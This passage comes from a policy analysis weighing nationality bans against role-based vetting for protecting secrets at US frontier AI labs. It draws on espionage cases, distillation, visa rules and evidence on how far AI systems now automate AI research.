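Ding is the only one of the six whom the narrowest rule would certainly have stopped. The widest rule would have stopped four, but with a much worse effect on H. Six cases chosen because they are well known or instructive cannot give a value for c, but they make it hard to believe that any of these rules would bring c close to 1.

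These cases also offer little support for the argument about coercion. Fuchs and Hall volunteered out of political conviction. Ding wanted to run a company. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors have described a job offer, not a threat. Governments may well coerce AI researchers, and a frightened employee who talks to an official on a visit home leaves less evidence than one who plants a recorder. But the public evidence that governments threaten people's families comes mostly from dissidents, so applying it to engineers is an inference.

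### Routes that an employment rule leaves open

A rival can get a lab's secrets without having anyone on the lab's staff. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Officials also suspected a China-linked group of getting into Anthropic's Mythos, which would not have required anyone on Anthropic's staff.

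In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their warning is a reason to set p fairly high. But we can't tell from it how much of the danger comes from foreign employees, and if agencies are behind on every kind of theft, a hiring rule would address only one.

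A company can distill a model by collecting its answers through customer accounts, which requires no theft in the usual sense. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build a competitor in their terms of service.

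Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, which matters for S. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American labs have been losing much of their lead through their own products, and excluding foreign staff would not have prevented that. Officials sometimes cite distillation together with insider theft as a reason for tighter controls on people, but distillation is an argument for checking customers.

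Rivals can also read what researchers publish, or work out a method once they know it exists. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar abilities, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Nobody outside the companies can be sure how much DeepSeek discovered for itself and how much it learned from OpenAI's outputs or from gossip. Still, OpenAI's advantage lasted about four months after the preview, which limits how much its secret could have been worth to a thief at that point. A theft during the ten months when OpenAI kept o1 to itself could have been worth more.

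Foreign governments can also recruit citizens. To get information on Twitter's users, Saudi agents approached both Alzabarah, a Saudi, and Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, and prosecutors said he had received a luxury watch and several hundred thousand dollars. If a limit made foreign employees harder to reach, recruiters would presumably spend more on citizens. That would reduce c over time, even if the limit worked well in its first year.

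Finally, researchers move between companies. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so methods spread quickly among American labs, and a rival needs to get into only one. A limit on three companies would protect a method much less once former employees had taken it to a start-up with foreign staff and weak security.

### What the known cases can tell

Known cases can support almost any value of p. The cases of Ding and Alfozan amount to two alleged attempts by insiders at American AI companies from 2022 to 2026, or 0.4 a year. If attempts happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in two years is 55%. If investigators find only one in ten, at least one attempt in two years is practically certain. But p is the chance of a *damaging* leak, and there is no public proof that either man gave a Chinese lab anything useful, so a strict count of damaging leaks from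 these two cases is zero.

The cases that reach court probably understate the danger in some respects. A former CIA official told CNBC that the OpenAI case was "probably the tip of the iceberg". Investigators are more likely to notice 2,000 uploaded pages or a recorder behind a television than a conversation, and they are more likely to catch clumsy thieves like Ding. Hall was never prosecuted, so a count of convictions in 1960 would have included the foreign-born Fuchs but not Hall, one of the most important American spies.

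Hall's absence from such a count also shows how convictions can overstate foreigners' share of the problem. Investigators find more spies where they look harder, and from 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department looked specifically for cases linked to China under its China Initiative. Employers who watch foreign staff more closely than Americans will also catch more foreign staff, even if both leak at the same rate. A drafter who took c from the share of foreign nationals among known thieves could therefore set it too high.

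V is also hard to estimate. Prosecutors describe what someone took, but not how much of it a rival managed to use. If the FBI stops a theft early, its consequences look trivial, even though the next thief might succeed. And when a Chinese lab makes a sudden advance, outsiders can't tell whether it stole the method or developed it itself.

S multiplies three uncertain numbers, so modest disagreements about each produce very different answers. These illustrative values cover a two-year period, and someone familiar with the cases could defend any of the three rows.

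| View of the danger | p | c | V | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks are rare and secrets don't last | 20% | 10% | 1 month | 0.02 months |
| In between | 50% | 25% | 3 months | 0.4 months |
| Spies are common and secrets are valuable | 90% | 50% | 8 months | 3.6 months |

The highest estimate is 180 times the lowest. The labs could narrow that range more easily than outsiders, because they know how many people have learned each important method and which of those people a given rule would cover. They also see attempted thefts that never reach court. To get a better estimate before imposing a limit, a government could ask the labs for this information in confidence, along with how long competitors took to find the same methods on their own.

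## Weigh the effects and choose rules while human researchers are essential

A government that can't measure S can still compare rules by testing each against the same assumed risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a damaging leak over 24 months (p), and the leak would save China six months of progress (V). A rule that prevented every such leak would deny China three months of progress on average. Real rules prevent only some leaks, and they also slow research. These numbers, like the others in the comparison, are illustrative.

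### Three rules over two years

The government could exclude all foreigners from frontier research, exclude only citizens of one country (here China), or let labs hire anyone and vet by role, checking people according to what their jobs give them access to. H, R and S are in months.

| Rule | H | R | Share of leak risk removed (c) | S | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all foreigners | 3.2 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.5 | −2.7 |
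| Exclude one country's nationals | 1.2 | 0.6 | 30% | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Vet by role | 0.1 | 0.05 | 30% | 0.9 | +0.75 |

The values of H come from the earlier formula, with a = 0.5 and labs losing 25%, 10% and about 1% of their research labour after hiring replacements. For R, the rules add 8.5%, 5% and 0.4% to China's research labour. The total ban removes only half the risk because hackers, customers and American spies can still get secrets out.

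Vetting and the one-country ban both remove 30%. The ban does so by keeping out every Chinese citizen, honest or not, and has no effect on anyone else. Vetting misses some spies but covers Americans and Saudis as well as Chinese citizens.

An R of 1.0 is probably too high for the total ban, since few Indian or British researchers would move to Beijing. But even with R at zero, the total ban would shorten the lead by 1.7 months and the one-country ban by 0.3 months.

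### What would reverse the result

A rule breaks even when V equals (H + R) / (p × c). The break-even value is about 17 months for the total ban, 12 for the one-country ban and one for vetting. V can't be much larger than the lead, which the experts cited earlier put at seven to ten months. If they were right, neither ban would break even at these odds, even if the thief took everything.

The bans look better if labs are short of chips. If a is 0.25 instead of 0.5, H and R for the one-country ban total about 0.9 months, which equals the value of the leaks it prevents, so the lead stays the same. The total ban still shortens the lead by about 0.7 months. Two officials who agree about the number of spies could therefore disagree about a China ban because they disagree about how short of chips labs are.

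The one-country ban would have a much harder time overtaking vetting. It loses 1.65 months more than vetting does, so with the original p and V it would have to remove 55 percentage points more of the leak risk.

However, nobody has measured how much risk vetting removes, and 30% may be far too high. If vetting removes only 5%, its benefits barely offset its losses when a leak is worth six months, and the one-country ban does better once a leak is worth more than about 13 months. Vetting could also take up more of the labs' research labour than the table assumes. If its checks and internal barriers used 7%, the whole gain would disappear.

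### Vetting by role, step by step

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used technology control plans for decades to manage foreign employees' access. Just Security proposes that frontier labs adapt these plans. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

Suppose a lab hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa to test whether its unreleased models can help people break into computers.

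1. The lab works out what her job requires. She has to question unreleased models and read their answers, but she doesn't need to copy the weights.
2. It decides how closely to check her. For most employees, it is enough to check their legal status and search government lists of restricted people. Employees who question unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, also need a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards need the closest scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks. For them, Just Security suggests adapting the government's guidelines for security clearances, which consider foreign influence and financial vulnerability, among other things.
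3. It reviews her contacts and conduct. The reviewer asks about regular travel to certain countries, business or financial ties there, and continuing contact with their agents or citizens. Phoning her mother in Chengdu counts as contact with a Chinese citizen, so the reviewer has to judge how much risk a contact creates.
4. It gives her the access her job requires and logs her prompts and the models' responses. The log discourages misuse, and it gives the lab a record if it later has to report a violation to the government.
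5. It applies for a licence if she would still receive technology that she can't lawfully see without one, and keeps her away from that part of the work while BIS decides. The earlier steps should leave only a few jobs that need a licence.

Just Security's proposal is about foreign employees. The 30% in the comparison is based on the lab also checking Americans in the same jobs, because checks on foreigners alone would have missed the American spy Theodore Hall.

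The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging a conference room at OpenAI, shows what a contacts review can add to a check of legal status. The status check probably would have ended once it turned up his green card. But he had said on a podcast that he and other Saudi technology workers had formed a group that advised organisations in the kingdom, according to a New York Times report quoted by Slashdot. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that he was also a part-time partner at a venture capital fund aiming to expand the Middle East's technology industry. Neither activity is improper, and many immigrants have similar ties. Rejecting everyone with such ties would in effect restore a nationality ban.

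Labs already do some of this. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic says it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks, and it has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI keeps its private meeting rooms in a separate area with its own access rules. Meta's superintelligence lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

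Access tiers protect weights better than they protect methods, because a researcher who improves training has to know how the lab trains its models. The lab has to rely mostly on its judgement of her character and circumstances. It could split up projects so that each team knows only part of the method, but that would slow down the Americans too. A government that cares mainly about algorithmic secrets should therefore assume a lower c for vetting than one that cares mainly about weights.

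### Legal obstacles

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits secret checks on workers. An employer that commissions an investigative report from an outside firm must disclose the inquiry in writing, get the worker's written permission and let her request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of herself. Just Security suggests that Congress override the procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

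That would solve Lyons's problem, but a copy of the report also lets an innocent person find out that an investigator has confused her with someone else. After so many failed prosecutions of Chinese researchers, such mistakes are easy to imagine. If Congress takes away the right to a copy, it could let a reviewer from outside the company see the file and hear the employee's side.

Under the arms-export rules, applying for a licence for a Chinese national doesn't help, because US policy is to deny it. A lab also can't always tell in advance whether a model's answer will contain technology covered by the ordinary export rules or by the arms rules. Just Security proposes keeping the affected employees out of work designed to get weapons-related answers from a model, such as some tests for chemical or nuclear knowledge, while letting them use models for other work. Some employees would still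 lose tasks because of their nationality, but very few would lose their jobs.

### Help promised in Memorandum 11

A lab can ask an engineer whether she knows anyone in the Chinese government, but it can't easily find out whether her old classmate works for an intelligence service. American agencies may know, and the memorandum on helping AI companies secure their models could lead them to share that information. The president signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, and the agencies' 120-day deadline for setting up partnerships with the companies passed on 3 October.

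The promise is fairly weak. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared intelligence about threats, joint security research and better protection for data centres. An agency could comply without vetting anyone, and the memorandum gives companies no right to demand help.

If the agencies do help, they could keep the sensitive evidence and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Just Security expects this to reduce the conflict with California law. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further, arguing that the federal government should treat frontier lab security as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies.

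But a lab has to trust the agency that vets its staff. In court papers in March 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, cited Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China as one of the concerns behind the Pentagon's conflict with the company. A company that already fears visa action against its staff may hesitate to give the Pentagon a completed questionnaire about each employee's relatives and debts. It would have less to fear if the agencies could use the answers only for access decisions and had to keep them from immigration officials.

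### Pressure that begins after hiring

The senators who want Chinese nationals out of the national laboratories argued that Beijing could force an honest researcher to talk after investigators have cleared them. Constantin reported that Anthropic raised a similar concern in a filing before its stock-market listing in November, warning that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join.

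A single check before hiring would miss this danger. Suppose half the risk vetting was supposed to remove comes from people who come under pressure later, and the lab catches none of them. Then c falls from 30% to 15%, and vetting lengthens the lead by 0.3 months instead of 0.75. The objection is serious, but later pressure would have to remove five-sixths of vetting's assumed effect before vetting stopped being worthwhile.

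Continuous checks can recover some of the loss. Reviewers may notice unexplained money or a sudden change in travel, but a threat to an employee's parents may leave no trace that an employer could find. Access limits help in such cases because they work whatever the employee's motive. Nobody can force her to hand over weights she can't copy. A lab also needs to make it safe for employees to report being approached, because they will stop reporting if it suspends everyone who does.

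A nationality ban doesn't remove this danger either, because it doesn't cover a naturalised American with parents in China. To cover her, lawmakers would have to restrict some citizens because of their family origins, which would be much harder to defend in court.

### Basic security first

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has argued for fixing labs' basic security before restricting who can work in them. The earlier example of overlapping leaks supports his argument. In that example, excluding every foreign employee saves 0.6 months. Halving the 50% chance of a leak by another route saves 1.2 months, and preventing such leaks altogether saves 2.4.

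Many basic security measures are routine and cost little compared with replacing a quarter of a research workforce. Monitoring for large file transfers to personal accounts might have caught Linwei Ding much sooner, and OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room by searching for such devices.

Once a lab has closed the other routes, foreign employees make up a larger share of the remaining risk. Even then, excluding them would save only 1.2 months in the same example, far less than the 4.2-month total of H and R for the total ban.

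### Combining strict labs with easier immigration

Some people who want tighter security inside labs also want to make it easier for skilled foreigners to move to the United States. These goals are compatible because a visa doesn't grant access to a lab's secrets. A Chinese researcher who settles in Boston isn't working for a lab in Beijing. Even if export rules keep her out of frontier research, she may take another technology job and free an American to do that research. In related advice on the federal government's AI plan, IFP (2025) listed "superstar AI talent" as a priority alongside better export controls.

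Easier immigration could make up for much of the progress lost to a ban. If it increased American research labour by 10%, American labs would make about 1.2 months of extra progress over two years, as much as they would lose under the one-country ban. But the government could admit those researchers without imposing the ban, so this is an argument for easier immigration and not for exclusion.

Opponents worry that admitting more people from China would give its intelligence services more people to recruit. How much this matters depends on what limits spying. If each new arrival adds the same small chance of a leak, p rises with the number of arrivals. If Chinese intelligence has enough officers to handle only a limited number of sources, more arrivals may make little difference. Vetting is useful in both cases, because most immigrants will never have a job with access to a frontier lab's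 secrets.

The two halves of the proposal can also conflict. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover green card holders, so if the security half relies on that rule, making green cards easier to get would gradually weaken the restriction. Vetting by role avoids this problem because it depends on a person's job rather than their immigration status.

### OpenAI's call for faster citizenship

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI called for faster citizenship in April, describing foreign hires as a "national strategic asset" and saying that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. She also estimated that a significant number of OpenAI's employees, including Chinese nationals, were not US citizens. OpenAI would benefit from faster citizenship, and a ranking of the top 300 researchers is hard to check. But if half of the best researchers are foreign, a lab that hires only citizens can't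 hire any of that half.

Faster citizenship would mainly reduce H, by removing the risk that a researcher has to leave. In spring 2025 the government refused a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian at OpenAI who had lived in the United States for 12 years. Aaj English TV's *Canadian OpenAI researcher denied US green card, says scientist* reported that one colleague called Chen one of the best AI researchers he had worked with, and another said Chen was "essential" for GPT-4.5. Refusing a green card in a case like this doesn't protect secrets, because the researcher leaves with everything she knows.

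Citizenship could help protect researchers from coercion through their parents. Adult US citizens can sponsor their parents for green cards without waiting for a place under the annual limits, so a new citizen could move her parents out of a foreign government's reach if they wanted to come. But citizenship doesn't remove the danger to relatives who stay behind. Congress could speed up citizenship for AI researchers more safely if labs kept checking people in sensitive jobs after they became citizens.

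### The visa system in late 2026

American visa rules affect most foreign researchers long before a lab considers hiring them. Neufeld (2026) told the congressional Joint Economic Committee that the United States recruits skilled immigrants mainly through its universities, and that H-1B visas and employment-based green cards mostly keep people who are already in the country. Offering more work visas later therefore can't make up for a policy that discourages students.

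Wang and Turner Lee (2025), in *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership*, report that foreigners make up 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields. In April 2025 the government abruptly revoked the visas of 1,800 foreign students and exchange visitors at 280 colleges and universities. Later that month it said it would restore their status, but some had already left the country and couldn't return to finish their degrees. Student visa applicants must now make their social media accounts public.

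A graduate who wants to stay usually needs an employer to enter her in the H-1B lottery. Wang and Turner Lee put the chance of winning at about one in four, or as low as one in seven by some estimates. Those figures predate a rule that took effect in early 2026 and gives applicants for better-paid jobs a higher chance. The rule should help frontier labs and hurt start-ups. Well-known researchers can also apply for an O-1 visa, which has no lottery, but a new graduate may not have enough achievements to qualify.

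A judge blocked the H-1B fee, and officials have only proposed a replacement. A frontier lab can afford the proposed $103,265 for a researcher it badly wants. A university laboratory or new company often can't, so a fee that applied to them would do more damage to the places where future lab staff train and get their first jobs. If officials also end the 60-day grace period after a job loss, someone forced out of a lab by a nationality rule would have almost no time to find other work in the United States, which would increase both H and R.

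The last stage is the green card. Congress limits how many employment-based green cards people from any one country can receive, so Indian and Chinese applicants wait longest. Wang and Turner Lee report that 400,000 Indian applicants are unlikely to get one in their lifetimes. They also cite a survey in which 60% of foreigners with American doctorates said they had trouble staying in the country, compared with 12% of doctorate holders in other countries. Canada attracted nearly 40,000 foreign-born graduates of American universities between 2017 and 2021. Britain offers a visa to recent graduates of leading universities worldwide, including 20 in the United States.

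The administration has no obvious plan to recruit AI researchers. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, largely avoided a question about how the administration intended to attract the best of them at the "Winning the AI Race" event in July 2025. In October 2026, the Hoover Institution's *America Is Closing the Door to Talent* warned that officials were rewriting the rules for recruiting scientists and engineers while the public argued about the border.

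None of these visa rules distinguishes someone who would handle model weights from someone who would study crop diseases. If the purpose is to protect AI secrets, the government could drop the proposed fee, keep the 60-day period and give AI graduates a faster route to a green card. It would lose almost no security if labs checked people before giving them sensitive access.

### The reply from advocates of tighter limits

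Advocates of a China-only ban can fairly say that the comparison assumes too little spying and too much success in catching it. If the chance of a damaging leak is 90% instead of 50%, and vetting removes only 5% of the risk, the ban beats vetting once a leak would shorten the lead by more than about seven months. For a leak that would shorten it by eight months, the ban adds 0.4 months to the lead and vetting adds 0.2. These assumptions are pessimistic but not absurd, since American counterintelligence has a long record of clearing people who turned out to be spies.

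If leaks are almost certain, the rival probably has several ways of getting secrets, so closing one of them does less good. With p at 90%, the ban may therefore remove less than 30% of the risk. If it removes only 20%, it shortens the lead by about 0.4 months, even when a leak is worth eight months.

Advocates might also say that labs would train and hire Americans if they had to. With the original p and V, if Americans replaced all of the lost labour, the one-country ban would lengthen the lead by 0.3 months and the total ban by 0.5. Labs might be able to replace that labour over ten or fifteen years, but doing so in two would require thousands of experienced researchers who don't yet exist.

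Adding a ban to vetting doesn't help much either. If vetting has already removed 30% of the risk, a one-country ban that removes 30% of the remaining risk saves another 0.6 months but loses 1.8.

The advocates' case is much stronger for the few jobs that allow someone to copy raw model weights. A thief who takes weights can use the model for cyberattacks straight away, and the lead in months doesn't include that harm. Very little research depends on giving any particular person this access. Suppose a rule denied it to Chinese citizens and reduced the labs' research labour by one-thousandth. H would be about 0.01 months, and R would be close to zero because the researchers would keep their jobs. With the original p and V, the rule would need to remove only 0.5% of the leak risk to offset these losses.

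To write such a rule, BIS could publish a short list of controlled activities, such as copying the weights of models above a stated capability, and require a licence before foreign persons from certain countries carry them out. Foreign researchers could then see which jobs were closed to them before deciding whether to move to America for one of the others.

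## Measure how much AI research AI systems do

The comparison of rules so far assumes that people are essential to AI research. If AI systems did enough of the research, a lab might lose little by excluding a foreign researcher, or that researcher might be one of the few people it still needed. To judge how close a lab is to that point, we have to measure what its AI systems do. The share of code that AI writes, which is the figure labs quote most often, is a poor guide.

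### Why the share of code misleads

Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. By autumn 2026, AI was writing over 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The figures cover different sets of code, but AI's share clearly grew a lot. The second figure comes from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for one of its newest models. In the same report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development.

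Writing code is only part of a research project, so AI can do nearly all the coding without speeding up the whole project much. Suppose researchers spend a third of their time writing code, and AI starts doing all of it instantly. They can then finish projects at most 1.5 times as fast. If they spend only a tenth of their time on code, the limit is about 1.1 times. The gain will be smaller still if they were mostly waiting for chips.

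Code that AI wrote may also have needed a lot of human help. Between April and September 2026, the share of Google DeepMind's code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% to 91%. But people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. If the 91% and 88% figures are shares of the same set of changes, at least 79% of those changes relied heavily on AI and also needed repeated human help.

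When code takes less time to write, people also ask for more of it. A researcher who would never have spent a week building a tool to display her results can now get one in an hour. That raises AI's share of the code without replacing any work she used to do. Some of the new code is needed only because people use AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's employees now build tools to keep track of what their agents are doing.

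### The stages of a research project

It is more useful to look at each stage of research separately. Suppose a lab wants its models to learn a skill from fewer examples.

| Stage | In this project | Evidence that AI systems do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Asking whether the order of the examples matters | Projects that agents propose pay off as often as those that researchers propose |
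| Designing experiments | Picking model sizes and a fair comparison | Researchers run agents' designs unchanged and get usable answers for no more computing power |
| Writing code | Changing the training software | The lab adopts most changes without a person guiding or correcting them |
| Running experiments | Starting the runs and fixing crashes | Agents control most of the computing power for experiments and rescue failed runs themselves |
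| Interpreting results | Deciding whether a small gain is real or luck | Agents' conclusions hold up when someone repeats the experiment |
| Deciding what to scale | Choosing whether to use the method in the next big training run | The lab follows agents' recommendations, and the large runs turn out as the agents forecast |

The evidence in each row covers work that agents finish without close supervision, because checking their work takes time too. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits what Anthropic gets out of its agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

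AI can therefore be involved in every stage without completing any of them alone. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, notes that some observers take AI's growing role in the labs as evidence that full automation is coming. They may be right, but a lab could get the same speed-up today from an assistant that helps with all six stages as from a system that does five of them unaided, and it would need far fewer people with the system.

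The last stage is more important than the time spent on it suggests. A manager may need only an afternoon to decide which method goes into the next large training run, but a wrong choice can waste months of computing power. If agents did everything else and recommended the wrong method half the time, the lab would depend heavily on whoever could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

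In the October report, Google also found that AI was automating some components of research but that people remained involved. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August, gave AI more credit in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

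According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), he had said on the company's podcast ten days earlier that AI agents already controlled some of the computing power for developing future Gemini models and used it to run experiments. But he acknowledged that the lab was still far from a full cycle in which AI systems build each new generation without people. Google did not disclose how much computing power the agents controlled, or how much of the recent progress came from automating research.

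The two accounts are compatible. Agents may have become much more useful after September, the last month in the report's figures on code. Improvements may also be getting harder to find, in which case AI could be a major factor in the gains while only helping the lab keep up its old pace.

Google also had different incentives in the two accounts. A safety report that found rapid acceleration would invite demands for stronger safeguards, while a lab chief competing with OpenAI and Anthropic benefits from describing his research as fast. The October account deserves more weight because it includes numbers. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of the pace of research, since a company can release several versions of the same work.

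### Anthropic's speed-up

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and looked at computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

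The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the pace with a year earlier. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

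We can use that estimate to roughly calculate AI's share of research labour. If Anthropic now works at twice its old pace and AI supplied 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. In the formula for H, the pace of research depends on labour raised to the power a. The table shows how much labour AI would have to add to produce that speed-up.

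| Responsiveness to labour (a) | Total research labour, as a multiple of the human labour | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 7.7 | 87% |

So the same speed-up could mean that AI does less than half of Anthropic's research labour or nearly nine-tenths of it. These percentages don't measure the share of researchers Anthropic could do without, because the calculation treats an hour of AI work as replacing some amount of human work. It would give the same result even if none of the agents could do useful work without a person directing them.

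The speed-up is also uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other labs' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR had only limited access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. Protecting that information is reasonable, but it means a government trying to judge a nationality limit has a conclusion and little of the evidence for it.

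Google's finding of no significant acceleration and METR's estimate of a doubling don't show that Anthropic has automated more of its research. Google was judging the whole research process, while METR was measuring how fast models improved on certain kinds of task.

Anthropic's own figures show that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. This ratio covers the whole company, including sales and contracts. It also counts hours rather than results, so an agent that spends a night on a failed approach adds as much as one that spends the night finding a better training method. The same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools, which is better evidence that the tools helped, although people may adopt a tool just when they have a project that suits it.

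In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to build an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also described a plan to build automated researchers that improve AI further. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has met such a target, because an "intern" could be a system that tidies up code or one that runs a small project for a month.

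### Where researchers disagree

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked for other companies or nonprofits. Seventeen broadly expected AI to get very good at writing code, then take on parts of research while people set the direction, and eventually carry out whole research projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves this way.

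They disagreed about how hard the later steps would be. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path of small improvements. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles that would require new ideas. One professor thought AI could search through the many choices involved in training a model, and saw nothing to stop it doing a doctoral student's work. A doctoral student argued, in effect, that this kind of search wouldn't produce ideas that change the field, because often nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

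Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that coming up with ideas was relatively easy and that telling good ones from bad ones was the hard part. If they are right, a lab could have agents that propose thousands of experiments and still need people to choose which ones to run. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some researchers saw it as an engineering problem, while others saw it as a physical barrier to very fast progress.

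The researchers also disagreed about whether outsiders would know how much AI research AI systems do. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, which would make public models a poor guide to automation inside those labs. These researchers mostly cited competition and the value of using scarce chips for research instead of for customers. A fifth expected public release, citing the labs' need for revenue.

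Each group had reasons to lean the way it did. Lab researchers had seen models the public hadn't, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier lab, and labs need to impress investors. Academics said their colleagues rewarded scepticism and might consider someone who talked about self-improving AI a crackpot.

The counts are rough. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through referrals and professional contacts. They also used an AI model to classify the answers shown in their charts. More importantly, the interviews predate the 2026 models. Most participants agreed that AI would first become good at coding, and this has largely come true. Whether AI can choose and judge research is still disputed, and that matters more for deciding how many people a lab needs.

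### Rejected papers and famous proofs

One way to test AI on that harder part is to give it a question that good researchers have answered in unpublished work. An experiment that drew attention in August 2026 did this with two machine-learning papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to investigate each paper's central question and write up what they found. The papers' authors then judged the results.

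The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the human judges rejected their papers. The design used unpublished work, so the agents could not look up the answer, and judges who knew the problem better than an ordinary reviewer would. But two papers are a very small sample, and an author may undervalue a good approach that differs from her own. People also gave the agents their questions, so the experiment did not test whether the agents could choose a question worth asking.

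Stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have come out since and might do better, though a more intelligent model isn't always more useful to work with. In the AI newsletter *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he was still mostly using Opus 5.5 in December.

The rejections seem odd given what AI did in mathematics the same year. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, followed the next day. OpenAI released both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, appeared in November. That question about prime numbers had been open since 1859.

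Differences in how easily results can be checked explain much of the contrast. Suppose an AI system is right once in every hundred attempts. If a computer can check proofs cheaply, the system can make a thousand attempts and keep the ten or so correct proofs. But if each attempt is an idea for training a model, and testing it takes $10,000 of computing power, finding one good idea costs about a million dollars. The test may also mislead, because a method that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one.

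An AI system's successes don't show how often it fails. Aletheia, an earlier Google DeepMind system, produced a mathematics paper without human help but got most of its answers wrong on a set of 700 open problems, The Decoder reported. Today's models are much better. Even a low success rate can be enough in mathematics, though, because nobody has to build on the wrong answers.

Developers can also use automatic checks to train models, rewarding a model millions of times for correct proofs or programs that pass their tests. They can't automatically check whether a research question is interesting, so a model may improve much faster at writing proofs and programs than at judging research questions.

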